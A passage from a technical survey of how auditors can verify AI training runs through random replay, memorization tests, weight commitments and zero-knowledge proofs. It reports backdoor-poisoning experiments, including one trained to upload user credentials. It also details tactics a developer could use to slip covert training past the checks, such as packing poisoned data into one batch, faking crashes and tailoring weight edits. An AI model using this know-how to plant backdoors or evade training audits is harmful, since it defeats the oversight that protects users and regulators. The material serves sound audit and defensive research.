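| 5 | 4.9% | 23% | 76% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 94% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.2% |

Random replay is thus very good at finding widespread tampering and nearly useless against a single altered step.

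These figures hold only if replay always exposes an altered step. If half of the altered steps fall within the auditor's tolerance, the chance of catching at least one of 250 at $p$ = 1 percent drops from 92 to 71 percent. If the auditor replays whole segments, $m$ is the number of altered segments, so fifty altered steps give the auditor fifty chances if each is in a different segment, but only one if they are all in the same segment.

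No random selection rule can guarantee a better chance of catching one altered segment than uniform sampling does. If the auditor can replay 10 segments out of 1,000, the segments' probabilities of being checked add up to 10, so at least one has a probability of 1 percent or less, however the auditor weights them. A developer who knows the weights will alter that segment. Favoring some segments helps only if the developer has a reason to avoid altering the others.

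A 1 percent chance of being caught is also a weak deterrent. Choi and colleagues assume a developer who lies only when the lie is very likely to succeed, and a 99 percent chance of success surely qualifies. To offset the expected gain from cheating, the penalty for being caught would have to be at least 99 times what the developer gains by succeeding.

### Drawing the sample after the commitment

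A developer who could predict which steps the auditor will check would tamper only with the others, so the auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has committed to the record.

If the auditor waits until the run ends to draw the steps to check, the developer has to keep every checkpoint until then. Liu and Sharma draw the steps during training instead. For each step, their software records commitments to the batch and to the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. It then hashes these with the earlier record and a single-use number, and converts the hash to a number between 0 and 1. If the result is at most $p$, the software replays the step. Otherwise the developer can discard the saved state immediately, which saves a lot of storage.

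Computing the draw from the developer's own commitments lets a developer who dislikes the result change something trivial in the batch and hash again. At $p$ = 1 percent, the first attempt would nearly always be enough. Liu and Sharma prevent this by mixing in a secret that changes after each use. They assume that the developer can't extract the secret from software running on the developer's own machines, so the draw is unpredictable only if that software is secure. A public random value released after each commitment would avoid the assumption but add some waiting.

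The developer could also restart the whole run until the draw misses every altered step, but Liu and Sharma prevent this by counting an abandoned run as a failure. They add that restarting would be impractical, because at $p$ = 1 percent it would take 100 full training runs on average. That seems wrong when few steps are altered. The expected number of runs for $m$ altered steps is $1/(1-p)^m$, which is about 1.01 for one step, 12 for 250, and 100 for about 458.

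A developer could cheat more easily by claiming a hardware crash whenever the draw selects an altered step, then reloading an earlier checkpoint. The auditor should therefore insist on replaying any step drawn before a crash, even if the developer later discarded it.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

Whether these odds are acceptable depends on how many steps a developer would have to alter. The best evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an outsider adds harmful documents to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text.

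The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and the two smallest sizes also trained on half and twice that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and ran every combination three times. They chose this behavior partly because they could measure it without further training.

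The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

An outsider's documents end up in the declared data, so a segment containing them would replay perfectly, and the auditor could find them only by examining the data. The result matters for replay as an estimate of how little undeclared training a developer would need.

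Later work suggests that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents at their document length, and then trained the model further on clean data. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5 percent when it was a rare string. In a single run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rate fell to 1.4 percent. However, success rose with model size throughout the range they tested.

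In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pretraining, a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data, and it became common from about 1,000.

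### Spreading the documents out or packing them together

If a developer secretly added 250 documents at random points in a long training run, they would alter about 250 steps, and an auditor replaying 1 percent of steps would have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of them. Liu and Sharma tested this kind of tampering by adding, removing and swapping training sequences while checking 1 percent of updates. Their detection rates matched the theoretical ones almost exactly. They describe detection as nearly certain for any amount of data large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack.

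That conclusion depends on the altered data being spread evenly across the run. A developer, unlike an outsider, can choose when the model sees each document. It can also write as many documents as it likes, while an outsider has a limited supply, so its main concern is to limit the number of altered steps. If all 250 documents went into one batch, the auditor's chance of checking an altered step would fall from 92 percent to 1 percent.

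It's not clear that a single batch of 250 documents would work. The closest experiment is another by Souly and colleagues, who resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and published checkpoints. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, using batches in which every example was poisoned. The backdoor worked well after four such batches, whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches.

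Each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches contained about 4,000. Packing therefore seems to require far more documents. In runs where 10, 25 or 50 percent of a batch was poisoned, Souly and colleagues also found that the model needed more poisoned examples when a larger share of each batch was poisoned. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behavior, however many examples each update contains.

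A developer who alters only four steps is unlikely to be caught by an auditor who replays 1 percent of the training run. Replaying 1 percent of steps gives the auditor a 3.9 percent chance of detection, and replaying 1 percent of segments gives a 1 percent chance if the four steps are consecutive and fall in one segment. More complicated behaviors need more examples, but that doesn't help the auditor much. Nobody seems to have tested whether packing works for the credential backdoor, but if it did, 1,000 examples in batches of 32 would fill 32 steps, and replaying 1 percent of steps would catch them only 27 percent of the time.

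Unlike an outsider, a developer can also change the learning rate, or edit the weights directly without training on anything. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. I think the auditor should therefore plan for the possibility that only one training step was altered.

Backdoors can fade, which may narrow the search. The Pythia backdoor weakened slowly during further clean training, and fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English almost removed it. A developer therefore has some reason to tamper late, so the auditor has some reason to replay more of the end of the run. But the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived three later stages of clean training, so the auditor can't ignore the beginning.

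### A memory test for every segment

Replay takes a lot of computation because it repeats the training. Measuring a model's loss on a document takes only about a third as much computation as training on it, and a small sample of documents may be enough. Choi and colleagues use these loss measurements in a test that needs little enough computation for an auditor to run it on every segment.

Like their check of the data order, the test relies on models briefly overfitting to what they have just seen. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues define a memorization score

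$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\left[L(d', W)\right] - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is the validation set. A positive score means that the model predicts this document better than it predicts an average unseen one. Some documents are simply easier than others, so the auditor looks at how much the score changes over a segment:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

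Suppose the loss on a document falls from 3.30 to 3.10 over a segment, while the average validation loss falls from 3.25 to 3.24. The score rises by 0.19, from −0.05 to 0.14. This increase suggests that the document was in the segment, but only weakly, because losses on individual documents are noisy.

The main experiment used GPT-2, with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The average score for each of the 18 segments peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then gradually declined. The pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues scored a model trained on the same data in another order, so it reflects the order of training.

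### Estimating how much data the developer left out

A developer might skip safety data it claims to have trained on, or fabricate some of the checkpoints. To estimate how much of a segment's data was skipped, the auditor compares the model's performance on that data with its performance on the validation set. The model should perform similarly on skipped documents and validation documents, since it wasn't trained on either.

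The auditor first finds the level below which the lowest 10 percent of validation jumps fall. Among documents the model really trained on, far fewer than 10 percent should fall below it. Choi and colleagues call the share that does the "fraction below quantile", or FBQ. Write $\Pi_i$ for the declared documents of segment $i$, $p$ for the chosen quantile (10 percent here, and unrelated to the replay probability), $W_i$ for the checkpoint that honest training would have given, and $W'_i$ for the one recorded by a developer who skipped a share $\kappa$ of the documents. Then approximately

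$$\text{FBQ}(\Pi_i, p, W'_i) = (1-\kappa)\,\text{FBQ}(\Pi_i, p, W_i) + \kappa\,\text{FBQ}(D_v, p, W'_i)$$

The first term on the right can't be negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound on the missing share:

$$\kappa \le \lambda = \frac{\text{FBQ}(\Pi_i, p, W'_i)}{\text{FBQ}(D_v, p, W'_i)}$$

For example, suppose 1 percent of the documents in an honest segment fall below the level. Then $\lambda$ is 1/10, and the auditor concludes that at most 10 percent are missing. If the developer skipped half of the segment, the skipped half contributes 5 percentage points to the share below the level and the rest contributes 0.5, so $\lambda$ is 5.5/10 and the bound is 55 percent, close to the true 50 percent.

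Because $\lambda$ is only an upper bound, a high value doesn't prove that anything is missing, but the auditor can use it to choose which segment to replay. The derivation treats the skipped documents as a random sample of the segment. A developer who skipped only documents that closely resembled others in the segment would probably get a lower $\lambda$, because the model would predict the skipped documents well anyway.

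Choi and colleagues tested the bound by leaving out 0, 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data in GPT-2 training. With a sample of 1 percent of the data and 20 random seeds, $\lambda$ consistently separated the honest segments from the altered ones, even when only 5 percent was missing. It also gave a good bound for Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for one with 70 million.

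The test also exposed two kinds of false training record. In one, the record switched from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier segments. In the other, the developer replaced real checkpoints with weighted averages of an early and a late one. The validation loss looked smooth, but the averaged checkpoints lacked the usual peak in memorization for the segment just before them.

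The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of frontier models, but it weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Late in the run, scores for recent and unseen documents were hardly distinguishable in the smallest Pythia model but still distinguishable in the 1-billion-weight model.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report related evidence from somewhat larger models. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, checking whether each one gave higher probability to documents that its base model had seen later in training. In all but six cases, the correlation between probability and training order was so strong that it would arise by chance less than about once in 100 million times. An auditor could use this test to confirm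 that a final model descends from the declared run. But nearly all of these models passed despite their additional training, so a pass gives the auditor little evidence about whether the developer trained the model further in secret.

### What the test costs

The cost of the memory test is easy to work out. For each segment, the auditor computes four sets of losses, each on a sample 1 percent the size of the segment. Two sets are for the segment's own documents, at the checkpoints before and after it. The other two are for validation documents and for training documents from the whole run, which the auditor uses to check the data order. If computing a loss takes a third as much computation as a training update, the total is

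$$4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the computation for the original run. This leaves out hashing the data and, more importantly, all replay.

In the full protocol, the auditor uses the tests that need little compute mainly to choose which segments to replay. The auditor selects a segment if its data order looks wrong, if $\lambda$ is too high, if the validation loss jumps, or if the weights moved unusually far compared with neighboring segments. The auditor then adds some segments at random, because if a developer added data to every segment, all the weight changes would be larger and none would stand out.

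### Why it misses a secret addition

The memory test can only score documents that the auditor has. If the developer trains on undeclared documents as well as all the declared ones, the declared documents still leave their usual traces, so the test does not detect the addition. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by adding either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more text from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code, to one segment of the GPT-2 run. The memory test showed no difference in either case.

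Both additions moved the weights noticeably further than in neighboring segments, and replay then confirmed the tampering. A developer could try to hide the extra movement by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but $\lambda$ will rise if that amount is large.

A backdoor needs far less data than this. One GPT-2 segment contains about 490 million tokens, so the 5 percent addition was about 25 million. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is less than 0.1 percent of the segment. Swapping them for declared documents would not help the auditor much either. With 5,000 steps between checkpoints, $\lambda$ for the 1-billion-weight Pythia model was about 5 percent even when nothing was missing, so a gap of 0.1 percent would be lost in it. (Token counts are only a rough guide to how far the weights move, since strange text can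 have a larger effect than ordinary text.)

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't detect small amounts of copyrighted text or small edits to the weights. They add that a developer might shrink a suspicious weight change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. Liu and Sharma compared the memory test with random replay and found that the memory test could not reliably detect added data.

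The test is still worth its 1.3 percent, since it makes large omissions and invented checkpoints hard to hide anywhere in the run. But if an undeclared update is small enough to stay off the list of suspicious segments, the auditor will find it only through the random replays. In a run like the GPT-2 one, replaying 2 of the 18 segments at random would give an 11 percent chance of finding it, and reaching 95 percent would require replaying all 18.

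## Committing to the weights at every step

Random replay leaves most of a training run unexamined. If the developer keeps a full checkpoint only every thousand steps, the record contains nothing about the weights in between. Liu and Sharma therefore record a short commitment to the weights at every update. A program running alongside the training software writes the commitments to a signed log and replays about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random.

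Nobody replays the other 99 percent of updates. The commitments are there to ensure that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended. Any undeclared change then has to happen inside a recorded update, where a replay could find it, and the developer can't substitute clean weights when that update is replayed.

### What the log contains

The log begins with hashes of the initial weights, the initial optimizer state and the update function, which is the compiled code for one training step. For every update, the program adds a signed entry containing a hash of the previous entry and commitments to the batch, weights and optimizer state. The program uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it with a one-way function, so someone who steals a key can't re-sign earlier entries.

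The batch gets one hash as a whole and another for each run of $L$ consecutive tokens, so that an auditor can look up a passage. With $L = 4$ and one token per word, "the cat sat on the mat" has three such runs. An extra space changes the hash of a whole document but only the hashes of the runs that contain it, so hashing runs makes it easier to show that a text is absent. A paraphrase would still go undetected, and a passage's absence from the log shows that it was absent from training only if there were no undeclared updates.

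The program computes sums over the optimizer state using fresh random multipliers, which it keeps hidden and then discards. Two different states give the same result with probability at most one half per round, so the chance that they match in all 20 rounds is at most about one in a million.

### Sketching a small matrix

Liu and Sharma hash a much smaller summary of the weights, called a sketch. They multiply each weight matrix $W$, which has $d$ columns, by a fixed $d \times l$ matrix $Q$, with $l$ smaller than $d$. This reduces each row of $W$ from $d$ numbers to $l$.

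Take a matrix with two rows of four weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 4 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the sketch keeps two numbers per row, the plain sum and a weighted sum with multipliers −3, −1, 1 and 3. (The real method draws $Q$ at random and scales its columns to length 1, which doesn't affect the argument.) The first row gives 6 and 2. The table shows what happens if the developer alters that row.

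| Change to the first row | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| (0.5, −1, 0.5, 0) | 6 | 2 |

Altering one weight changes the plain sum. Altering two can preserve the plain sum if the changes cancel, but the weighted sum then changes. Preserving both sums requires altering at least three weights. In general, a change that preserves the sketch must satisfy $l$ equations for each row. No change to $l$ or fewer weights in a row can satisfy them all, so an undetected change must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in every row it touches.

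This helps the auditor because the program ends a replay with a spot check. After comparing the replayed sketch and optimizer state with the recorded ones, it compares one weight chosen at random. In the example, the invisible change alters three of the eight weights, so the spot check has a three in eight chance of finding it. If the developer could hide a change to a single weight, the chance would be one in eight.

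### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem states that an honest run always passes. One of the two soundness theorems covers a developer who trains honestly and then releases other weights. The chance of passing is negligible, because the log also contains a full hash of every released checkpoint. The other covers a run with $k$ invalid updates. Leaving aside a negligible chance that the cryptography fails, such a run passes with probability at most

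$$\left(1 - p\,\frac{g}{N}\right)^k$$

where $p$ is the share of updates that the program replays, $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights that an invisible change can alter. A larger sketch raises $g$, and so does a change that touches more rows.

The worst-case guarantee is very weak. Suppose a model has 2.02 billion weights in rows of 2,048, and the sketch keeps 1 percent of each row, or 21 numbers. A change to one row can then be invisible to the sketch while altering as few as 22 weights. With 1 percent of updates replayed, the guaranteed chance of catching such a change is about one in 9 billion. Keeping half of each row would raise this only to about one in 200 million.

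Ordinary undeclared training is much easier to catch. It changes nearly all the weights, and the sketch with them, so any replay of the affected update will reveal it, which gives the full 1 percent chance of detection per update. The weak bound matters only if a developer tailors the change to the sketch. Comparing all the weights on a replayed update, instead of one, would fix this. The replay already computes them, and the extra work would be needed on only the 1 percent of updates that are replayed. Every kind of change would then have the same 1 percent chance of being detected.

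The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. To save memory, the software recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new weights, but in floating-point arithmetic this doesn't always return the original numbers. An honest replay could therefore differ slightly from the record. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma count two sketches as different only if they differ by more than about one part in 100,000. Such a tolerance can't work on a hash of the sketch, because even the smallest difference in the sketch changes the hash completely.

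### Hashing everything instead

A developer whose training repeats exactly could skip the sketch and hash all the weights, so that any change to them would be detected. *OPEN-1B* hashed the weights, optimizer state, gradients and data at every step. This took about 6 seconds per step, which was 4.9 percent of the running time on one eight-GPU machine and 21.4 percent on six such machines, where the training itself ran faster. The hashing ran on CPUs, and the team expects that moving it to the GPUs would remove nearly all of the delay.

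The hashing takes much less time in fine-tuning with LoRA because so few weights change. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), hashing the complete training state added at most 0.74 percent to the time per step for models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Making the training repeatable slowed it far more, and the total slowdown for the 7-billion-weight model was 13 to 50 percent, depending on sequence length.

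### The experiments

Liu and Sharma tested their system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, replaying 1 percent of updates. For the largest, which they split across two graphics chips, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. Most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer state off the chip and writing the log. Chips that share a model spend part of each step waiting for each other, when much of the copying can happen. Frontier runs use thousands of chips, however, and replaying an update there might mean restoring the state of the whole cluster.

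Detection rates for inserted, removed and substituted data followed the sampling formula. The memory test could not match these rates for insertions. Liu and Sharma also compared their system with full checkpoint-and-replay, which they attribute to Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026). In that method, the developer copies the complete weights and optimizer state off the chip and later replays random updates from the copies. Liu and Sharma report that their system was much faster on a model with 100 million weights.

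The speed advantage would probably be smaller against a better-tuned version of checkpoint-and-replay. Liu and Sharma themselves work out what happens if the developer saves the state at only a fraction $r$ of the updates and replays forward from the last saved one. If copying the state takes time $c$ and replaying an update takes time $t$, the average extra time per update is

$$c\,r + \frac{t\,p}{2}\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

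The first term is the time spent copying. The second is the time spent replaying training from the last saved state to the selected update, which is half an interval on average. If copying takes as long as a training step and $p$ is 1 percent, saving at every step doubles the training time, while saving at every fourteenth step adds only about 14 percent.

Developers can also store less. In the SciCheck system, Nguyen and colleagues commit to all of an epoch's checkpoints with one Merkle root, draw the segments to check, and let the developer delete the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests on small models. They warn that fixing the total number of draws and revealing them epoch by epoch has a weakness, presumably that a developer who has seen the last draw knows the rest of the run will not be checked. Liu and Sharma avoid this by making a separate draw at every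 update.

Liu and Sharma also altered the weights directly. Random changes throughout a model of 100 million weights led to rejection almost every time. When they changed only particular parts of the model, the sketch missed some of the changes, but those hardly affected the model's outputs on six test inputs. Six inputs are enough to show that a change is harmless on average, but they would be very unlikely to set off a backdoor with a secret trigger.

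Because the log reveals the projection, Liu and Sharma also tested an attacker who knows it. The attacker started from an honestly trained model and searched for weights that would change its behavior on chosen text, preserve its behavior on training text and leave the sketch unchanged. The sketch detected every altered model they report, and keeping the sketch error small made it harder to change the chosen behavior without damaging the rest of the model's behavior.

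This is encouraging, but it shows only that one search method failed on one small model. Some changes to the weights leave the sketch unchanged whenever it is smaller than the matrix, as in the example with three altered weights. The full hash of the released checkpoint protects much better than the sketch against someone who edits a finished model.

### Trusting a program on the developer's machine

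These results all depend on a program that runs on a machine the developer controls. In the fast version, the one Liu and Sharma timed, the program is an obfuscated virtual machine. Obfuscation scrambles the program's code and secret keys together, which is supposed to prevent someone who can read every byte from extracting the keys or changing what the program does. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. The program also shares a Python interpreter with the developer's own training code. It guards against interference by repeatedly checking fingerprints of its functions and blocking certain operations, a protection they describe as best-effort.

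They gave the software to an AI model, Kimi K3, and asked it to reverse engineer the program and produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They say this was not a full professional security audit. A frontier developer could spend months on the problem with its own specialists and control over the operating system and the chips, so the test is only weak evidence that the program would hold up in an audit.

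The auditor also has to know the starting weights and optimizer state. When these come from an existing model, Liu and Sharma assume that inspection would reveal anything the developer hid in them, but researchers have proved that inspection can miss a backdoor in some simple kinds of model.

A developer could also hide training data in the code of the update function, which would let the model learn things that never appeared in a declared batch. Liu and Sharma therefore limit the function's size. The limit would have to be tight, because the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens, which fit in less than a megabyte. The certificate commits to the function without revealing it, so the developer can keep the training method private, but an auditor who wants to rule out hidden data should insist on reading the code.

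### If someone breaks the program

A developer who broke the program could commit to weights that never existed, choose which updates to replay and sign replays that never happened. The hash of the optimizer state would fail too, because it depends on the multipliers staying hidden. The soundness theorem for invalid updates would no longer apply.

The log would then be only an ordinary ledger. The developer couldn't change entries that the auditor had already received, and the released weights would still have to match their hash. But *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out, for reinforcement learning, that an intact log doesn't establish that the claimed training produced it. An auditor with the data, code and starting state could retrain the model and compare it with the log. Because the log contains hashes rather than weights, the auditor would have to repeat the run from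 the beginning unless separate checkpoints were available.

The trusted program isn't needed if the auditor performs the replays. In Xia and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the whole record before the auditor selects steps at random, then opens the checkpoints and batches for those steps. They tested this on 100 steps of fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model, after planting two false reports and a skipped update in the record. The auditor selected ten steps and rejected the record at the eighth one it checked, where the reported size of the update was false. This took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

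In this arrangement, the auditor sees the weights and data, and the developer has to keep them until the draw. Each saved state takes about 24 gigabytes for a 2.02-billion-weight model trained with AdamW at four bytes per number.

### Replacing the program with a proof

If the developer won't show the weights to anyone, a zero-knowledge virtual machine could replace the obfuscated program. It runs an ordinary program and produces a cryptographic proof that the unaltered program gave the stated output. Liu and Sharma assume such a machine in their formal proofs, but their figure of 1.19 times the running time does not apply to it.

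The developer who produces a zero-knowledge proof can see the information it hides from the auditor, so the random draws would have to come from a public source outside the developer's control. The proof would also have to cover the replay itself. If it covered only the hashing and record-keeping, the developer could feed in a false replay result.

Replaying an update this way would be very slow. A training step takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a single sequence of 2,048 tokens needs about 25 trillion operations in the 2.02-billion-weight model. A general-purpose machine that could prove 100 million operations per second would need almost three days for that one sequence.

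Proof systems designed for neural networks are much faster. Liu and Sharma cite one, zkDL, that takes less than a second to prove an update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving an update of the 2.02-billion-weight model would take up to about three and a half minutes, and larger batches could take longer. They consider this too slow for proving every update. But if the developer had to prove only a random 1 percent, proving would take an average of about 2 seconds per update, which might be acceptable for a run whose steps already take several seconds.

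## Proving training in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets an auditor check a training run without repeating it, seeing the weights or trusting a program on the developer's machine. The developer publishes commitments to the data, the starting weights and the final weights, and a proof that the declared procedure produces the final weights from the starting weights and exactly that data. The auditor can check the proof in less than a second, but producing it takes the developer far more computation than the training did.

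Proof systems of this kind work on equations between whole numbers, so the developer first has to express the training in that form.

### Turning a gradient step into equations

The whole numbers run from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, and sums and products wrap around at $p$, as hours do on a clock. These numbers form a finite field. Several of the systems below use a $p$ of around $2^{255}$, far larger than any ordinary quantity. Negative numbers wrap around too, so $-3$ is $p-3$. A finite field allows exact addition, multiplication and division, but it has no rounding and no useful way to rank numbers by size.

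The developer represents fractions as integers by multiplying them by a fixed scale and rounding. With a scale of 1,000 (real systems use powers of two), a weight of 1.250 becomes 1,250, a gradient of 0.372 becomes 372 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 10. The learning rate times the gradient is 3,720, which includes the scale factor twice. Dividing by 1,000 and rounding gives 4. Subtracting this from 1,250 gives a new weight of 1,246, which represents 1.246. The exact value is 1.24628.

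The developer also has to prove that the rounding was honest. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, do this with an equation and a range condition. If $b$ is the rounded value of $a/c$, then

$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

In the example, $2 \times 3{,}720 + 1{,}000 = 8{,}440 = 2{,}000 \times 4 + 440$, and the remainder of 440 is within range. To move the weight by 104 units instead of 4, the developer would need a remainder of −199,560, which in the field is a number close to $p$ and far out of range. If a programmer forgot to include the range condition, the developer could choose any $b$ and solve for $r$, and the system would accept any update.

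The scale has to be fine because updates are small. With a learning rate of 0.001, the update in the example would be 0.372 units, which rounds to zero, so the weight would never change. But proving a training step takes longer at a finer scale. In ZKAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, raising the scale from $2^{12}$ to $2^{15}$ increased the time to prove a step on one image from 47.5 to 328 seconds. At the finer scale, fixed-point training came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit training on three image datasets.

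### Checking a matrix product at one point

Most of the computation in a training step consists of matrix products. This is true of the backward pass too: if a layer computes $Y = XW$, the gradients for $X$ and $W$ are themselves matrix products. Take

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

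Multiplying the matrices again would take as much work as the original computation. The auditor instead picks two random numbers, $u$ and $v$, blends the rows with the multipliers $1-u$ and $u$, and blends the columns with $1-v$ and $v$. If $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, the row multipliers are −1 and 2, and the column multipliers are −2 and 3. The rows of $X$ blend into (5, 6), the columns of $W$ blend into (8, 10), and all of $Y$ reduces to 100, which matches $5 \times 8 + 6 \times 10 = 100$. If any entry of $Y$ were wrong, the two results would differ for nearly every choice of $u$ and $v$.

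In a real layer, the remaining sum has thousands of terms. A method called sumcheck reduces it to one. The developer writes the terms as values of a polynomial at 0 and 1, here

$$g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t^2$$

The auditor checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$, then picks a random $t$, say 4. The auditor now only has to check that $g(4) = 144$ is the product of the two blended matrices at $t = 4$, which it is, since $9 \times 16 = 144$. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds.

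Suppose the developer changes the last entry of $Y$ from 50 to 51. The blended value becomes 106, and the developer needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as $43 + 18t + 2t^2$. At $t = 4$ this gives 147 instead of 144. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, so with about $2^{255}$ possible values of $t$, the developer has essentially no chance of avoiding detection. The auditor must choose $t$ only after receiving the polynomial, for the same reason that an auditor draws segments to replay only after the developer commits.

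The auditor still needs to know that the 9 and the 16 came from the committed matrices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments that anyone can combine in the same way as the rows. Without seeing either row of $X$, the auditor can multiply the commitment to the first by −1 and add twice the commitment to the second to get a commitment to (5, 6). The developer then proves that −3 times the first entry of this hidden row plus 4 times the second equals 9. In the full protocol, random masks also hide intermediate values like 9 and 16, because each would leak a little about the weights.

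This step reduces a statement about $Y$ to one statement about $X$ and another about $W$. Since $X$ is the output of an earlier operation, the developer and auditor can repeat the step backward through the network until the remaining statements involve only committed or public values.

### Tables for everything else

Neural networks also need operations that aren't sums or products. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the developer commit to the size and sign of every input. An input of −3 has size 3 and sign 0 (a positive input has sign 1). Three equations then cover both passes:

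$$\text{input} = \text{size} \times (2 \times \text{sign} - 1), \quad \text{output} = \text{size} \times \text{sign}, \quad \text{gradient out} = \text{gradient in} \times \text{sign}$$

Exponentials have no such simple equations. For these, the developer and auditor agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair used in the training appears in the table, without revealing which ones. A random multiplier first combines each pair into one number. If the secret numbers are $s_i$, the table entries are $t_j$, and the developer used entry $j$ a total of $m_j$ times, then at a random value of $\beta$

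$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

If the table contains 10, 20 and 30 and the secret numbers are 20, 20 and 30, both sides equal $2/(\beta+20) + 1/(\beta+30)$. A secret number of 25 would add $1/(\beta+25)$ to the left side, and no set of counts could make the right side match except at a tiny fraction of the values of $\beta$. Range conditions, like the one on the remainder above, work the same way, with a table of the allowed numbers.

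Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is the hardest common operation to prove. Its exponentials cover too wide a range for a single table, so Liang and colleagues split each score into digits, look up the exponential of each digit and multiply the results. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, softmax took 56 to 64 percent of their proving time. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the earlier systems zkDL and Kaizen did not implement softmax. A classifier can avoid it by training on a different loss, but a standard language model uses it in every attention layer.

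### Joining the steps

The proof of each training step refers to commitments to the weights and optimizer state before and after that step. Two consecutive proofs are linked if the commitment after the first step matches the commitment before the second. An auditor could check a million proofs this way, but it would be slow.

Recursion replaces the separate proofs for each training step with a single proof. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can prove that the check succeeded. The proof for step 2 then covers both the arithmetic of step 2 and the existence of a valid proof for step 1. By the last step, one proof covers the whole run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which works this way, so its proof size and checking time don't depend on the number of steps. The developer can also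 join proofs in pairs, as in a Merkle tree, so that many machines can work at once.

Sun and colleagues save work differently, by stacking similar operations from different layers and training steps into one large operation and proving them together. This is possible because the developer first commits to all the intermediate values, so the proof doesn't have to follow the order of the training. Stacking $N$ matrix products adds only about $\log N$ to the part of the proof that covers the multiplication, instead of multiplying it by $N$.

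### What the auditor learns and has to assume

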